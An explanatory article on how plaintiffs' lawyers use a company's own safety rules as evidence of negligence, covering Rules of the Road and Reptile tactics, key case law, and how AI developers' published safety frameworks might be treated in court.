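# How plaintiffs' lawyers use a company's own safety rules against it, and how this would work on AI safety frameworks

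## What are these tactics, and how does a negligence case reach a jury?

In American injury lawsuits, lawyers for the injured person (the plaintiff) often build the case on safety rules that the company they are suing wrote for itself. They get the company's witnesses to agree under oath that a rule matters, then show that the company didn't follow it. In a hypothetical case, a delivery company's manual requires a brake check before any van leaves the depot. One morning a van fails to stop at a crossing and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian's lawyer later asks the depot manager under oath what the check is for, and the manager says that it prevents deaths. The lawyer then produces that morning's log, in which the line for the brake check is blank.

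That exchange doesn't depend on a statute or an expert, and a juror who has never run a fleet of vans can follow it. The company would also have trouble arguing that the rule is excessive, because it wrote the rule itself.

Two manuals for plaintiffs' lawyers shaped the practice. *Rules of the Road* (2006), by Rick Friedman and Patrick Malone, sets out a method for turning a vague legal standard into a short list of concrete requirements that the defendant cannot credibly dispute. *Reptile: The 2009 Manual of the Plaintiff's Revolution*, by the trial consultant David Ball and the lawyer Don Keenan, uses the same sort of rule but presents the breach as a danger to the whole community, including the jurors. It started what LexisNexis' *The Reptile Theory* (2020) describes as a movement, with its own seminars and retreats. In Lockridge's *Don't Let Your Fleet's Safety Manuals Hurt You in Court*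 (2024), Doug Marcello, a lawyer who defends trucking companies, says that everybody talks about the reptile theory and hardly anyone talks about rules of the road, though rules of the road is older.

AI developers now write safety rules too. An AI safety framework is a developer's published document on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does about them. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires the largest developers to publish one and comply with it. A lawyer might want a framework as evidence because it is the developer's own written account of what careful conduct involves. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026) warns companies that plaintiffs can recast such language as a duty the company imposed on itself and then failed to meet. The wording may not be firm enough to support that argument. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier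 Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found the commitments in twelve frameworks so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

### Negligence and "reasonable care"

The usual legal claim in a case like the pedestrian's is negligence, which covers harm caused by carelessness. Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* says that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Some states may decide that AI models are products, which would also allow product liability claims, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

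FindLaw's *What Are the Elements of Negligence?* gives the four things a plaintiff has to prove:

- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff some care. A company that puts vans on the road owes it to the people who use the road.
- Breach: the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, the level of care that the law requires.
- Causation: the breach brought about the injury, and an injury of that kind was foreseeable.
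- Damages: the plaintiff suffered a real loss.

The plaintiff must prove these by a "preponderance of the evidence", which U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains as more likely than not. A company's own rule bears mostly on breach and may not help prove causation. If the van's brakes were sound and the driver was looking at a phone, the blank line in the log is embarrassing but doesn't show what caused the crash.

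Breach is also the element on which the law gives jurors the least guidance. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), which California judges read to juries, defines negligence as a failure to use reasonable care. A person is negligent if they do something a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something such a person would do. The instruction then reads, "You must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted". It doesn't specify an interval between brake checks or list precautions. This omission is deliberate. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* quote a court's explanation that, because circumstances differ, ordinary care in one case might be negligence in another.

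Jurors have little trouble applying the standard of reasonable care to car accidents, because most of them drive and think they know what a careful driver does. The standard is harder to apply to less familiar decisions. *Rules of the Road* (Friedman and Malone, 2nd ed., 2010) illustrates this with a case that Friedman handled in Alaska. A school bus company had placed an eight-year-old girl's stop on the far side of a rural road with a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, and the driver had told her to be across before the bus came. A car hit her while she was crossing on a dark winter morning. The company argued that the far side had a wider shoulder, where waiting was safer, and that a route with stops on the near side would have meant longer rides for the children and more expense for the district. Each option had drawbacks and risks, and the instruction on reasonable care gives a juror no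 obvious way to say that the company chose wrongly.

Friedman and Malone think this vagueness favors defendants. In their view, confused jurors prefer to do nothing, which means no verdict for the plaintiff. Jurors who do settle on a meaning for "reasonable" can make up their own, and Friedman and Malone believe decades of corporate publicity against lawsuits have biased those meanings toward defendants. Both are advocates for the plaintiffs' side writing from experience, and they offer no data. Defense lawyers argue instead, according to *Minimum Safety Standards in Tort Litigation* by Rubinowitz, Torgan and Rubino, that the law requires reasonable care, not perfection, and that a lawyer who keeps telling jurors the defendant should have done more is quietly raising the standard after the accident.

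An internal safety rule is a requirement that a company sets for itself in a manual, policy or public commitment. It does not usually settle the standard of care, but it gives the jury a specific factual question, such as whether anyone checked the brakes.

### From complaint to verdict

A civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint describing the injury, explaining how the defendant caused it and requesting a remedy from the court. The pedestrian's lawyer can cite an internal safety rule in the complaint if a copy is available, but often has to rely on what the company has made public. Marcello says that plaintiffs' lawyers search companies' websites and newsletters, and that slogans such as "safety is our top priority" are regularly used against the companies that published them. LexisNexis advises defense lawyers to treat safety rules in a complaint as an early sign of the Reptile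 strategy and to challenge weak claims immediately with a motion to dismiss, a request that the judge throw them out.

The next step is discovery, in which each side must give the other documents and information about the case. The plaintiff's lawyer gets the manual and the log this way, along with old versions of the manual and records of similar accidents, and can then compare what the company told its staff to do with what they did. In suits over AI systems, discovery also brings out early drafts of safety language and internal debates over design, according to *Product Liability and Safety* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026).

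Discovery may include depositions, in which a witness answers questions under oath before trial, usually in a lawyer's office, while a court reporter takes down every word. Lawyers often film depositions and may use parts of them at trial. The witness may be an employee who was involved, such as the driver, or a corporate representative, whom the company names to testify on its behalf about listed topics. In a deposition, the lawyer can get the company to endorse its rule and then admit that it skipped the step. Smaller admissions also help. In an exchange that Marcello sketched for Lockridge, a driver confirms signing for the safety manual and receiving it, then concedes having read only some of it.

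Before trial, both sides ask the judge for rulings. A defendant may move for summary judgment, arguing that no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff on the evidence. A company rule and an admission that the company broke it can help the plaintiff show that there is something for a jury to decide. Either side may also file a motion in limine, which asks the judge to admit or exclude evidence or argument before the jury hears it. According to the federal courts' glossary, reproduced in Public.Law's *motion in limine*, lawyers typically use the motion to keep the other side from even mentioning something so prejudicial that the judge could not undo the effect. The delivery company might ask the judge to exclude the manual, or to admit it but forbid the plaintiff's lawyer to tell jurors that skipped brake checks put their own families at risk. LexisNexis notes that judges often put off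 such rulings until the question comes up at trial, but that the motion still alerts them to it in advance.

If the case goes to trial, the court selects a jury. The judge, the lawyers or both question possible jurors to find out who cannot be fair, which American lawyers call *voir dire*. Where the judge permits it, the plaintiff's lawyer can ask how people feel about a company that does not follow its own safety rules. This helps identify bias and introduces the plaintiff's theme early.

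In the opening statement, each side tells the jury what it expects the evidence to show. A lawyer with a clear rule can present it before describing the accident, so the jurors already know about the brake check when they hear that the van did not stop.

Witnesses then testify, and the opposing lawyer cross-examines them. The rule is most useful here if the lawyer already got the witness to agree to it in a deposition. If the depot manager now calls the brake check a suggestion, the lawyer can read out the earlier answer or play the video of it.

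After the evidence, each side gives a closing argument and the judge instructs the jury, though courts differ on which comes first. Jury instructions state the law that jurors must apply, and in an ordinary negligence case they describe reasonable care in general terms, as the California text does. The plaintiff's lawyer can use the company's rule to make those terms specific, arguing in closing that a reasonably careful delivery company would have done what this one told its own drivers to do. The defense can reply that the manual requires more than the law does, and the jurors decide which side is right.

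### Damages and settlement

A jury that finds the defendant liable has to set the damages. Compensatory damages are meant to make up for the plaintiff's losses, such as medical bills, lost wages and pain. The jury can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others, but only for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness. California, for example, requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and its definition of malice includes a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. Some states cap punitive damages.

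That difference gives the lawyer a reason to ask the depot manager what the brake check is for. A blank line in the log suggests that somebody forgot the check, while the manager's answer establishes that the company knew what could happen if it was missed. If an email also shows that the manager told drivers to skip the check on busy mornings, the plaintiff can start to build a claim for punitive damages.

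Juries rarely hear any of this, because few cases reach trial. Federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 30, 2025, and 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. Excluding one category of 162,125 personal injury suits, the share was still only about 0.6%. Among federal traffic injury suits between citizens of different states, the category closest to the pedestrian's case, 37 of 5,333 went to trial. Trials were more common in 1990, when the overall share was 4.3%, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*.

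Juries also decide few cases in state courts, which hear most injury suits. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *How Low Can They Go?* (2025), a consumer group's digest of official statistics, covers sixteen states with usable figures on tort cases for 2024. The share of those cases resolved by juries ranged from 0.14% in Rhode Island to 2.3% in Minnesota.

These counts do not show how the other cases ended, and some of them ended in dismissal. But most lawsuits settle, and Justia's *Lawsuits and the Court Process* gives the usual reason, that a settlement costs less and is less risky than leaving the result to a judge or jury. Judges also encourage settlement. A plaintiff with hospital bills may not be able to wait years for a verdict that could award them nothing, and a company may pay a good deal to avoid an award it cannot predict or to keep its manager's testimony out of open court.

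The two sides base their settlement offers largely on what they guess a jury would do. In most cases only they will see a filmed deposition, but it improves their guesses. Both sides can watch the manager explain that the brake check prevents deaths, look at the log, and adjust their offers.

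## What can a company's own safety rules prove in court?

The brake-check rule's value in a settlement depends partly on what a judge would let jurors do with it at trial. In most American courts, jurors may treat a company's breach of its own safety rule as evidence of negligence, but they don't have to, and the breach alone doesn't prove it. They still have to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done.

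Violating a statute can have a stronger effect than violating a company rule. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under section 14 of its *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who violates a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and protect people like the victim, a rule lawyers call negligence per se. If a state law required the brake check, the blank line in the log could settle the question of breach. If only the company's manual required it, the blank line would count for less. In *Taddeo v. Tilton* (1936), New York's Appellate Division explained the difference by quoting an older statement that nobody can "fix the standard of his duty to others" by adopting private rules, which may require more or less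 than the law does.

AI safety frameworks are hard to place on either side of this line because California's Senate Bill No. 53 requires the largest developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a developer that departs from its framework might also violate a statute. Under the Restatement's test, an injured person relying on negligence per se would still have to show that the statute was meant to protect people like them from the kind of harm they suffered.

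Under Section 13 of the same Restatement, which deals with custom, a company's departure from what others in its position usually do is evidence of negligence if it increases the risk, but the jury does not have to find negligence. The section refers to the practice of the community or of others in like circumstances, so a rule that one company wrote for itself is not a custom under this section. But courts have mostly treated such rules the same way, as evidence that does not bind the jury. A plaintiff who can show that most delivery companies check their brakes every morning can use that custom as evidence along with the company's own rule.

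### Relevance and unfair prejudice

Jurors can weigh the manual only if the judge admits it. Federal courts apply two tests, and most states have close equivalents. Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The brake-check rule meets this low standard because, if a delivery company thought the check was worth doing, it is somewhat more likely that a careful one would do it. A rule in the same manual about washing the vans on Fridays would fail, because whether the vans were clean has no bearing on the crash.

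Under Rule 403, the judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence is not unfairly prejudicial just because it hurts the defendant. But jurors may mistake a company's rules for the law. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes this as a recurring problem with formal standards, because they can look so authoritative. A judge who shares the concern can still admit the rules and give a limiting instruction, which tells the jurors that the rules are only evidence.

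### Wal-Mart v. Wright

In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a jury instruction about a company manual was badly worded. Ruth Ann Wright had slipped in a puddle in the outdoor garden section of a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana, in July 1994. She sued for negligence, and Wal-Mart argued that she had been careless herself.

The two sides agreed to let the jury see the store's manual, which was a collection of employee documents. It required employees never to leave a spill unattended, to cordon off the area until the floor was safe, and to put out safety cones and guard the spill until it was dry. It was unclear whether these rules applied outdoors. The garden section's manager and a former assistant manager of the store testified that the manual covered only the inside of the store. Another former assistant manager said the same at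 first, then said that the parts about spills did apply outdoors. A former general manager called the manual a guide to cleaning up anything hazardous. A former employee who saw the fall testified that she would normally have swept up a puddle of that kind.

Wright's lawyer relied on the manual throughout the trial. During jury selection, he asked a potential juror how she would feel if she had not followed the procedures in her own employer's handbooks. She agreed that she would have fallen below what the company considered reasonable. In the opening statement, the lawyer told the jury that the manual was evidence of reasonable care, and in closing he read parts of it aloud.

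Wright's side also proposed a jury instruction about the manual, which the judge gave over Wal-Mart's objection. The first part let jurors consider violations of the manual along with all the other evidence, and Wal-Mart did not challenge that part on appeal. The judge then told jurors that such violations tended to show "the degree of care recognized by Wal-Mart as ordinary care". The jury set Wright's damages at $600,000 but found her 30% at fault, which reduced the award to $420,000. The Indiana Court of Appeals affirmed the award in *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2001), but the state's Supreme Court unanimously reversed it and ordered a new trial.

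The justices found two errors in the sentence about ordinary care. First, it assumed that Wal-Mart's rules matched Wal-Mart's own idea of ordinary care. A company can ask more of its staff than it thinks the law requires, and may do so for reasons unrelated to safety, such as looking tidy to customers or keeping spills off the merchandise. Second, it treated Wal-Mart's opinion as relevant. The standard of care is objective, so jurors have to measure the company against a reasonably careful one, not against its own beliefs. "This door swings both ways", the court wrote. A company's sincere belief that it is being careful is no defense if its conduct falls short, and aiming higher than reasonable care does not increase what it owes its customers.

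The court also reasoned, as a matter of policy, that companies can then follow best practices without turning them into legal obligations. Ramakrishnan has a related worry that the threat of liability will discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

After the ruling, the judge could no longer instruct jurors that the manual showed what Wal-Mart considered ordinary care, but Wright could still use the manual as evidence. Wal-Mart had never contested its admissibility, and the court accepted that Indiana precedent supported admitting it. At a new trial, her lawyer could presumably have shown jurors the same documents and argued that a reasonably careful store would have put out cones. Losing the instruction may not make much practical difference, because jurors who hear a company's manual read aloud can infer for themselves what the company considered ordinary care.

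Indiana judges have since applied *Wright* outside retail. In one case (Indiana Courts, 2010), Rosales sued over a school's response to a medical emergency. The trial judge listed the school's alleged failures and told jurors that Rosales needed to prove only one. The appeals court objected that this allowed jurors to find the school negligent merely for not putting together a first aid team, without asking whether reasonable care required one.

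Other states follow the same general rule. JD Supra cites a Texas appeals court for the point that internal policies "alone do not determine the governing standard of care", and the Indiana Supreme Court drew on decisions from Colorado and Florida.

### New York's exclusion of stricter rules

New York judges go further and reject some company rules as evidence of negligence. The leading example is the New York Court of Appeals' *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005). According to Estelle Gilson, she stood up at a performance in December 2001 to let a couple return to their seats after the second act had begun and the lights were down. The husband, who had Parkinson's disease and walked unsteadily, lost his balance and fell onto her, and she fell down four steps into the balcony railing. Under the opera's staff guidelines, ushers with flashlights should have escorted ticket holders when the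 lights were low, but the couple had come back alone.

The court ruled six to one for the opera, mainly because a theater has no legal duty to escort an unsteady patron. It added that the flashlight guideline required more than ordinary care, so breaking it could not count even as evidence of negligence. Judge G.B. Smith dissented. He thought the guideline showed that the opera recognized the importance of flashlights, and he would have let a jury decide whether the staff had acted reasonably.

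Four years later, in *Pomahac v TrizecHahn 1065 Ave. of Ams., LLC* (2009), the New York Appellate Division, First Department, stated the state's rule that a company's failure to follow its own policy may be some evidence of negligence, but not if the policy demands more than reasonable care. Bruce Pomahac had slipped in an office lobby on a rainy morning. When it rained, the building usually laid three long mats, which may have reached the place where he fell. He said there was only one short mat that day. The majority dismissed his suit because reasonable care does not require a particular number of mats, and the building had also put out a caution sign and had a man mopping.

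A rule's wording can therefore decide whether a New York jury hears about it. In *Lesser v. Manhattan and Bronx Surface Transit Operating Authority*, the judges held that the trial court should not have admitted a rule that bus drivers must "take every precaution for the safety of passengers and pedestrians", which is more than any reasonable person does. In another bus case, published by New York Courts, an appeals court approved evidence that a driver might have broken a rule about sounding the horn to alert a cyclist, because the rule asked for no more than the law did. New York Appellate Digest's *Allowing in Evidence Internal Rules Which Imposed a Higher Standard of Care* covers a case, apparently about a subway train, in which the plaintiff had to try liability again because the judge had admitted rules that were stricter than the law.

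The New York approach protects companies that set themselves high standards. But to decide whether a rule exceeds reasonable care, a judge must first decide what reasonable care requires, which is normally a question for the jury. Dissenting in *Pomahac*, Justice Moskowitz similarly complained that the majority had taken the case away from the jury without justification. The judge's decision would probably be harder with an AI safety framework. Judges are familiar with wet lobbies, but there is much less experience to show how much testing a reasonably careful AI developer does before releasing a model.

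### Hurwitz and Lu's survey

To study how courts use standards in suits over technology, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability" and for the names of engineering bodies. They read the results and kept 107 cases that discussed standards in a relevant way. They caution that the dataset is not comprehensive and is too small for statistical analysis.

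They also drafted much of the article with ChatGPT. They gave it case summaries and outlines they had prepared, asked it to look for further patterns, and had it write a first version of the survey and the part on AI, which they then revised. They also told it that at least one citation was wrong and asked it to find an example. Some errors remain. One footnote combines the names of a Pennsylvania case and a federal case from New York into one decision and attributes it to a Michigan court. The article is more useful as an overview than as authority on any one case.

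In general, a defendant almost never wins a case just by complying with a standard, and a plaintiff rarely wins just by showing that the defendant broke one. Judges spend more time on whether hearing about a standard would help or mislead the jury than on whether the standard defines reasonable care.

The survey covers internal policies much more briefly, in a single paragraph with three cases. Hurwitz and Lu's listed search terms target industry and technical standards, so their search may have missed many suits about company manuals. One of the three cases, *Saunders v. Consumers Energy*, fits the usual doctrine. By their account, a federal court in Michigan treated a power company's internal standards as relevant to whether it had taken due care, but not as binding. The company had also failed to meet a condition of a government permit, and that failure supported a finding of negligence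 per se. In another case, a manufacturer disputed that certain outside safety standards applied, but its own documents referred to them. The plaintiff could use those references to suggest that the company considered the standards relevant.

### What else a rule can prove

Besides helping to prove breach, the brake-check rule shows that the company knew brakes could fail and hurt someone, which makes it harder for the company to call the accident unforeseeable. A rule adopted a month after the crash would be weak evidence of what the company knew beforehand. Hurwitz and Lu describe a similar problem in a Mississippi case, where the court refused to treat a 1975 engineering standard as proof of what the industry knew in 1974.

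A rule can show that a precaution was feasible. If the company argues that checking every van each morning is impractical, the plaintiff's lawyer can point out that the manual required it and that drivers had filled in the log on other days. Under Rule 407, a plaintiff in federal court generally cannot use safety measures taken after an accident, such as adopting a new rule, to prove negligence, but can use them to prove feasibility if the defendant disputes it.

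When a company has published its rule, a customer may be able to sue over a false representation. Hurwitz and Lu describe a company that allegedly promoted its products as meeting a safety standard without testing whether they did. Such a claim depends on whether the statement was true and whether people relied on it. Showing that the standard was stricter than the law required would not help the company much, because it had told customers that it met it.

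Safety rules also matter for punitive damages, which depend partly on the company's state of mind. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts have treated compliance with safety standards as evidence that a company did not consciously disregard a danger. Breaking a rule can be evidence that it did, but only if someone knew about the rule and chose to ignore it.

Plaintiffs can make the more ambitious argument that the company took on a legal duty by adopting the rule. Och's warning about self-imposed duties concerns this kind of claim. Hurwitz and Lu write that courts usually want more than the rule itself, such as proof that somebody relied on the promise or that the company's undertaking increased the risk. The pedestrian had never read the delivery company's manual, so could not have relied on it. Users of an AI model who had read the developer's public commitments might have a better argument,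 though probably few have read them.

### Why product liability is different

A company's own safety rules are easiest to use against it in a negligence case, where the jury judges the company's conduct. In a strict product liability case, the plaintiff must prove that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless, so evidence of the maker's conduct can be irrelevant.

Pennsylvania takes this furthest. In 2023 its Supreme Court ruled in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* that a manufacturer could not defend a product's design by showing that it complied with industry standards or government regulations. Hurwitz and Lu explain that the court thought this evidence would draw jurors' attention away from the product and toward the manufacturer's conduct. The same reasoning should make it harder for a plaintiff to use evidence that a company skipped its own safety review, because that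 is also evidence of conduct. The plaintiff would have to connect the skipped review to a defect in the product.

Other courts are more willing to admit evidence of standards in design cases, because jurors often have to weigh a design's risks against its benefits or decide whether a safer alternative was possible. California allows evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing the feasibility and cost of an alternative design. Parties also raise standards when the plaintiff claims a warning was inadequate.

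A maker's product specification can matter more in a manufacturing defect claim than in a negligence claim. The plaintiff has to show that the product departed from its intended design, so jurors measure the product against the maker's own specification. If the van's maker specified a brake line of a certain thickness and fitted a thinner one, it would not matter whether the specification required more than reasonable care. A rule about how often to inspect the vans would not serve as this kind of standard, because it does not describe the product.

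Courts have not settled whether AI models are products, so it is unclear which approach would govern an AI safety framework. Many commitments in these frameworks concern what the developer will do, such as testing a model before release, and these fit more naturally into a negligence case.

### Predictions for AI cases

Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to affect trials first as evidence and only later, if at all, as legal requirements. They think a developer's documented internal processes may be the most concrete standard available to a court, because the industry is young and has few accepted engineering practices. Expert witnesses would use those processes to explain what careful development involves. The parties would argue over audit trails and whether the company had a defensible safety process. A developer that had followed its process could still lose if the process did not cover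 the danger that caused the harm.

They also doubt that courts will defer to AI engineers as they do to doctors, whose professional customs largely define the standard of care in malpractice suits. AI engineering is not a licensed, self-regulating profession, and its customs are too new to reflect much experience. Frequent updates would add another dispute, because a plaintiff could use a later safety patch to argue that the precaution had been possible all along, and the developer would reply that this penalizes companies for improving their models.

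These forecasts rest on analogies, mostly to cases about physical products and machinery. Courts may be slow to test them, because early suits over AI chatbots have tended to settle. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful death suit over a companion chatbot. A federal judge let the main claims proceed in May 2025, and by January 2026 the parties had reportedly agreed to settle.

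## How do plaintiffs' lawyers turn "reasonable care" into concrete rules?

A company rule that reaches the jury is usually only evidence, so the plaintiff's lawyer still has to persuade jurors to measure the company against it. Friedman and Malone's Rules of the Road method is meant to do that. Its list of requirements can draw on outside sources as well as the company's own documents.

Friedman came up with the method in 1996, near the end of an insurance trial in Alaska. His client, Sherrie Ace, had shattered her knee in a sledding accident, and the insurer Aetna had refused to pay her long-term disability benefits. She accused Aetna of bad faith, which meant she had to prove that Aetna had no reasonable basis for the refusal and that it knew this or recklessly ignored it, according to the appeals court's opinion, *Ace v. Aetna Life Insurance Company* (Schwarzer, 1998).

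Friedman thought the trial was going well, but he felt like he was "punching a paper bag". His expert had explained what Aetna did wrong, and Aetna's claims handlers had been evasive, yet the jurors didn't seem to grasp how bad the conduct was. He decided that they had no standard to judge it by, because few jurors know how a reasonable insurer handles a disability claim. Over a three-day weekend before closing arguments, he turned his expert's uncontested statements and the admissions of Aetna's witnesses into a chart of rules.

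The jury awarded Ace $127,009 in compensatory damages and $16.5 million in punitive damages. The introduction to *Rules of the Road* calls this a "substantial verdict" and doesn't mention that she lost most of it. The trial judge threw out the punitive damages. The appeals court held that the evidence could support some punitive damages but that $16.5 million was excessive. When the case returned to the trial judge, he capped them at $950,000 in *Ace v. Aetna Life Insurance* (Sedwick, 1999).

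It is hard to know how much the chart contributed, because Friedman also had strong evidence. When Ace's first lawyer asked for Aetna's claim guidelines, an Aetna supervisor wrote back that there were none. Aetna then produced guidelines in discovery, and its director of disability claims testified that analysts had to follow them. Under those guidelines, analysts were supposed to consider complaints of pain even without objective medical findings, but Aetna had told Ace that it needed "objective medical evidence". Ace had also sold her home and lived in her car for over a month.

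### Complexity, confusion and ambiguity

Friedman and Malone say that defendants who deserve to lose often win through complexity, confusion and ambiguity, which overlap. In a defense argument they invented, a disability insurer concedes that a thousand pages of medical records support the claim, but argues that one doctor's note, which says it is unclear why the patient hasn't improved, gave it a reasonable basis to delay payment. The records make the case complex, and the vague "reasonable basis" standard allows the insurer to build a defense on one line of them. Friedman and Malone accept that some cases are inherently complicated, but they also accuse defense lawyers of deliberately overwhelming jurors with irrelevant detail.

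Their remedy starts with the definition of "reasonable". The word can mean rational, moderate or showing sound judgment, but they want jurors to take it to mean "conforming with established standards or rules", a definition they took from a list of synonyms on a website. This definition helps plaintiffs but isn't quite the law. As the court explained in *Wright*, a company can break one of its own established rules and still have been reasonably careful. The method partly allows for this. *Rules of the Road Technique*, Criminal Legal News' slides summarizing the book, warns lawyers not to suggest, even indirectly, that their rules are the law. Lawyers therefore have to get jurors to define reasonable care by the rules without telling them that they must.

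### What makes a good rule?

A rule in this method is a requirement that the defendant do something or not do it. Jurors can then compare the requirement with what the defendant did. The slides list six further attributes, each of which deals with a way that a rule might fail at trial:

- Jurors can easily understand it. They may have to remember it through days of testimony. In *Build a litigation roadmap to establish the road rules*, Kuehn (2009), a jury consultant, recommends plain words and one idea per rule. She turns a technical railroad standard about restricted visibility into "When a train crew can't see well, they should slow down."
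- It is specific about what the defendant has to do. A rule that said only "be careful" would leave jurors with the same problem as the instruction on reasonable care.
- The defense cannot credibly dispute it. A witness who agrees gives the plaintiff common ground, and a witness who refuses looks foolish or callous.
- The defendant violated it, at least in spirit. Kuehn leaves out the rules a defendant obeyed, so that jurors don't weigh them against the ones it broke. In her example, a train crew stopped properly after hitting a pedestrian, and that doesn't go on the list.
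- It matters enough that proving the violation makes a verdict for the plaintiff much more likely. A minor breach takes up time and may make the plaintiff look petty.
- It exists to prevent the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered. This connects the breach to the injury, though the lawyer must still prove that obeying the rule would have made a difference.

Some of these attributes conflict. A specific rule is more useful to jurors, but a witness can more easily think of a situation in which a careful company would not follow it. Nobody would dispute a vaguer rule, but it would prove less. David Ball, who co-wrote *Reptile*, says in his foreword to Malone's *Winning Medical Malpractice Cases* that lawyers call his office almost every day for help with their rules, and that most of them find drafting harder than it looks.

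### Rules and principles

A rule states what the defendant must or must not do, and a principle is a general truth about safety that explains why the rule exists. Criminal Legal News illustrates the difference with a police officer's deposition. The officer agreed to the principle that innocent people can get hurt if officers don't follow their training, and to the rule that police should not use force just to teach someone a lesson.

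The principle alone would not help the plaintiff much. An officer can accept that training prevents injuries and still maintain that this arrest followed proper procedure. The rule prohibits a particular use of force, so if the evidence shows that an officer hit a suspect to teach him a lesson, jurors can see the violation. Merlin Law Blog's *How Rules of the Road Applies to Winning Property Insurance Cases* quotes the book's warning that principles can "float in the atmosphere of a case" without implicating the defendant. But jurors may see a rule without a principle as red tape. If they don't know why a company requires a form, they may not care that nobody filled it in.

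The lawyer can also use principles to find rules. Merlin Law Blog gives an example from the book, in which a surgeon with little experience of a procedure operated on a patient when more experienced surgeons were available. The lawyer starts from the principle that doctors put their patients' interests first. The general rule is then that doctors should do so when explaining the alternatives. Medical literature shows that experienced surgeons tend to get better results, so the rule for this case is that a surgeon should tell patients about choices that might lead to better outcomes.

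Lawyers often confuse rules with principles. Conley (2011), in *Authors take "Rules of the Road" further down the road*, lists this among the problems that the second edition of *Rules of the Road* set out to fix. The fix was incomplete, since the book tells readers to keep principles separate but still has an appendix headed "Bus Stop Safety Principles." The defense firm Brown & James, in *An Examination of the "Rules of the Road"* (2011), gives three sample "rules" for a trucking company's safety director. One says that the company must make sure its drivers don't drive while tired, which is a rule. Another says that talking on a cell phone can lead drivers to break other safety rules, which is a principle. The last says that the driver was using a phone at the time of the crash, which is an allegation about what happened.

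### Where the rules come from

The lawyer starts with the jury instructions, because these set out what the plaintiff has to prove. Criminal Legal News advises drafting proposed instructions at the beginning of every case and using their language in the rules. The lawyer can also draw rules from statutes, regulations and court rulings, and from any promises in contracts about how the defendant will do its work. Nonlegal sources include textbooks, professional articles, codes of ethics and industry guidelines.

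The defendant's own documents include policy manuals, training materials, quality-control procedures and mission statements, and Brown & James add websites and marketing. A company can't dismiss its own training manual as easily as a textbook, which it can call one author's opinion. A mission statement is just as hard to disown but usually too vague to serve as a rule without more work. Testimony, expert reports and admissions in the defendant's court filings can supply further rules or confirm existing ones.

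A rule can also come from common sense or ordinary morality. Because no document states such a rule, the lawyer depends more on getting a witness to agree to it.

The book's sample list for property insurance claims spells out a phrase like "reasonable basis" in eleven rules, including that an insurer must pay undisputed amounts within 30 days, investigate at its own expense, explain any denial in writing, and not deny a claim based on speculation. Jurors could check most of these against a claim file. But the list also requires an insurer to evaluate the claim "fully, fairly, and promptly", which jurors would find almost as hard to apply as "reasonable".

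### Building a rule for the bus stop case

Friedman and Malone return throughout the book to the Alaska case in which a car going about 55 miles an hour hit a girl crossing the road to her school bus stop. The bus was not in sight. Friedman argued that the girl should have waited on her own side of the road. The driver could then have picked her up there on the way west, or stopped on the way east, put out the bus's stop sign and flashing lights, and waved her across.

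The company defended stopping on the far side by citing the wider shoulder, shorter rides, lower costs and less delay to traffic. Friedman needed a rule that jurors could use to decide which of these considerations should count. According to Criminal Legal News, he got a witness to agree on cross-examination that a child's waiting area should be on the same side of the road as the child's home, unless that would be unsafe.

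This meets most of the tests for a good rule. It tells the company where to put the stop, a juror can understand it immediately, and it is meant to keep children from crossing roads to reach the bus. The company had plainly put the stop on the other side. It would also be awkward for the company to argue that children should cross a fast road when safety doesn't require it.

The last few words matter most because they limit the rule to one exception, for safety. A witness who accepts the rule has in effect conceded that shorter rides and lower costs don't justify putting the stop across the road from the child's house. That leaves the wider shoulder as the company's only main argument. The exception also made the rule easier to accept, since hardly anyone would agree that a child must wait on the near side even where it is dangerous.

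### From the complaint to closing argument

The lawyer puts some or all of the rules in the complaint so that the defendant has to admit or deny them. In discovery, the lawyer ties each document request to a rule or principle, so that a judge can see why the plaintiff needs the documents. In depositions, the lawyer tests the rules by asking the defendant's employees and experts whether they agree with each one and why it exists. If a witness objects to the wording, the lawyer can change it. Merlin Law Blog quotes the book's advice to let defendants redefine a rule in terms they can accept. The plaintiff loses little if the defendant also broke the reworded rule, and the witness will find it harder to reject that rule later.

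Before trial, the lawyer puts the rules near the front of the plaintiff's briefs, including any brief opposing summary judgment. By this stage, the lawyer should have cut the list to eight to twelve rules, or fewer. Kuehn would drop repetitive rules and any that don't help jurors answer a question on the verdict form. The lawyer then prepares three versions of the list. The jurors' version contains only the rules. The judge's version also cites the evidence for each rule, but not the legal authorities. The lawyer's own version is fully annotated and covers every rule that might become relevant, so the lawyer can quickly find the source if a witness disputes one.

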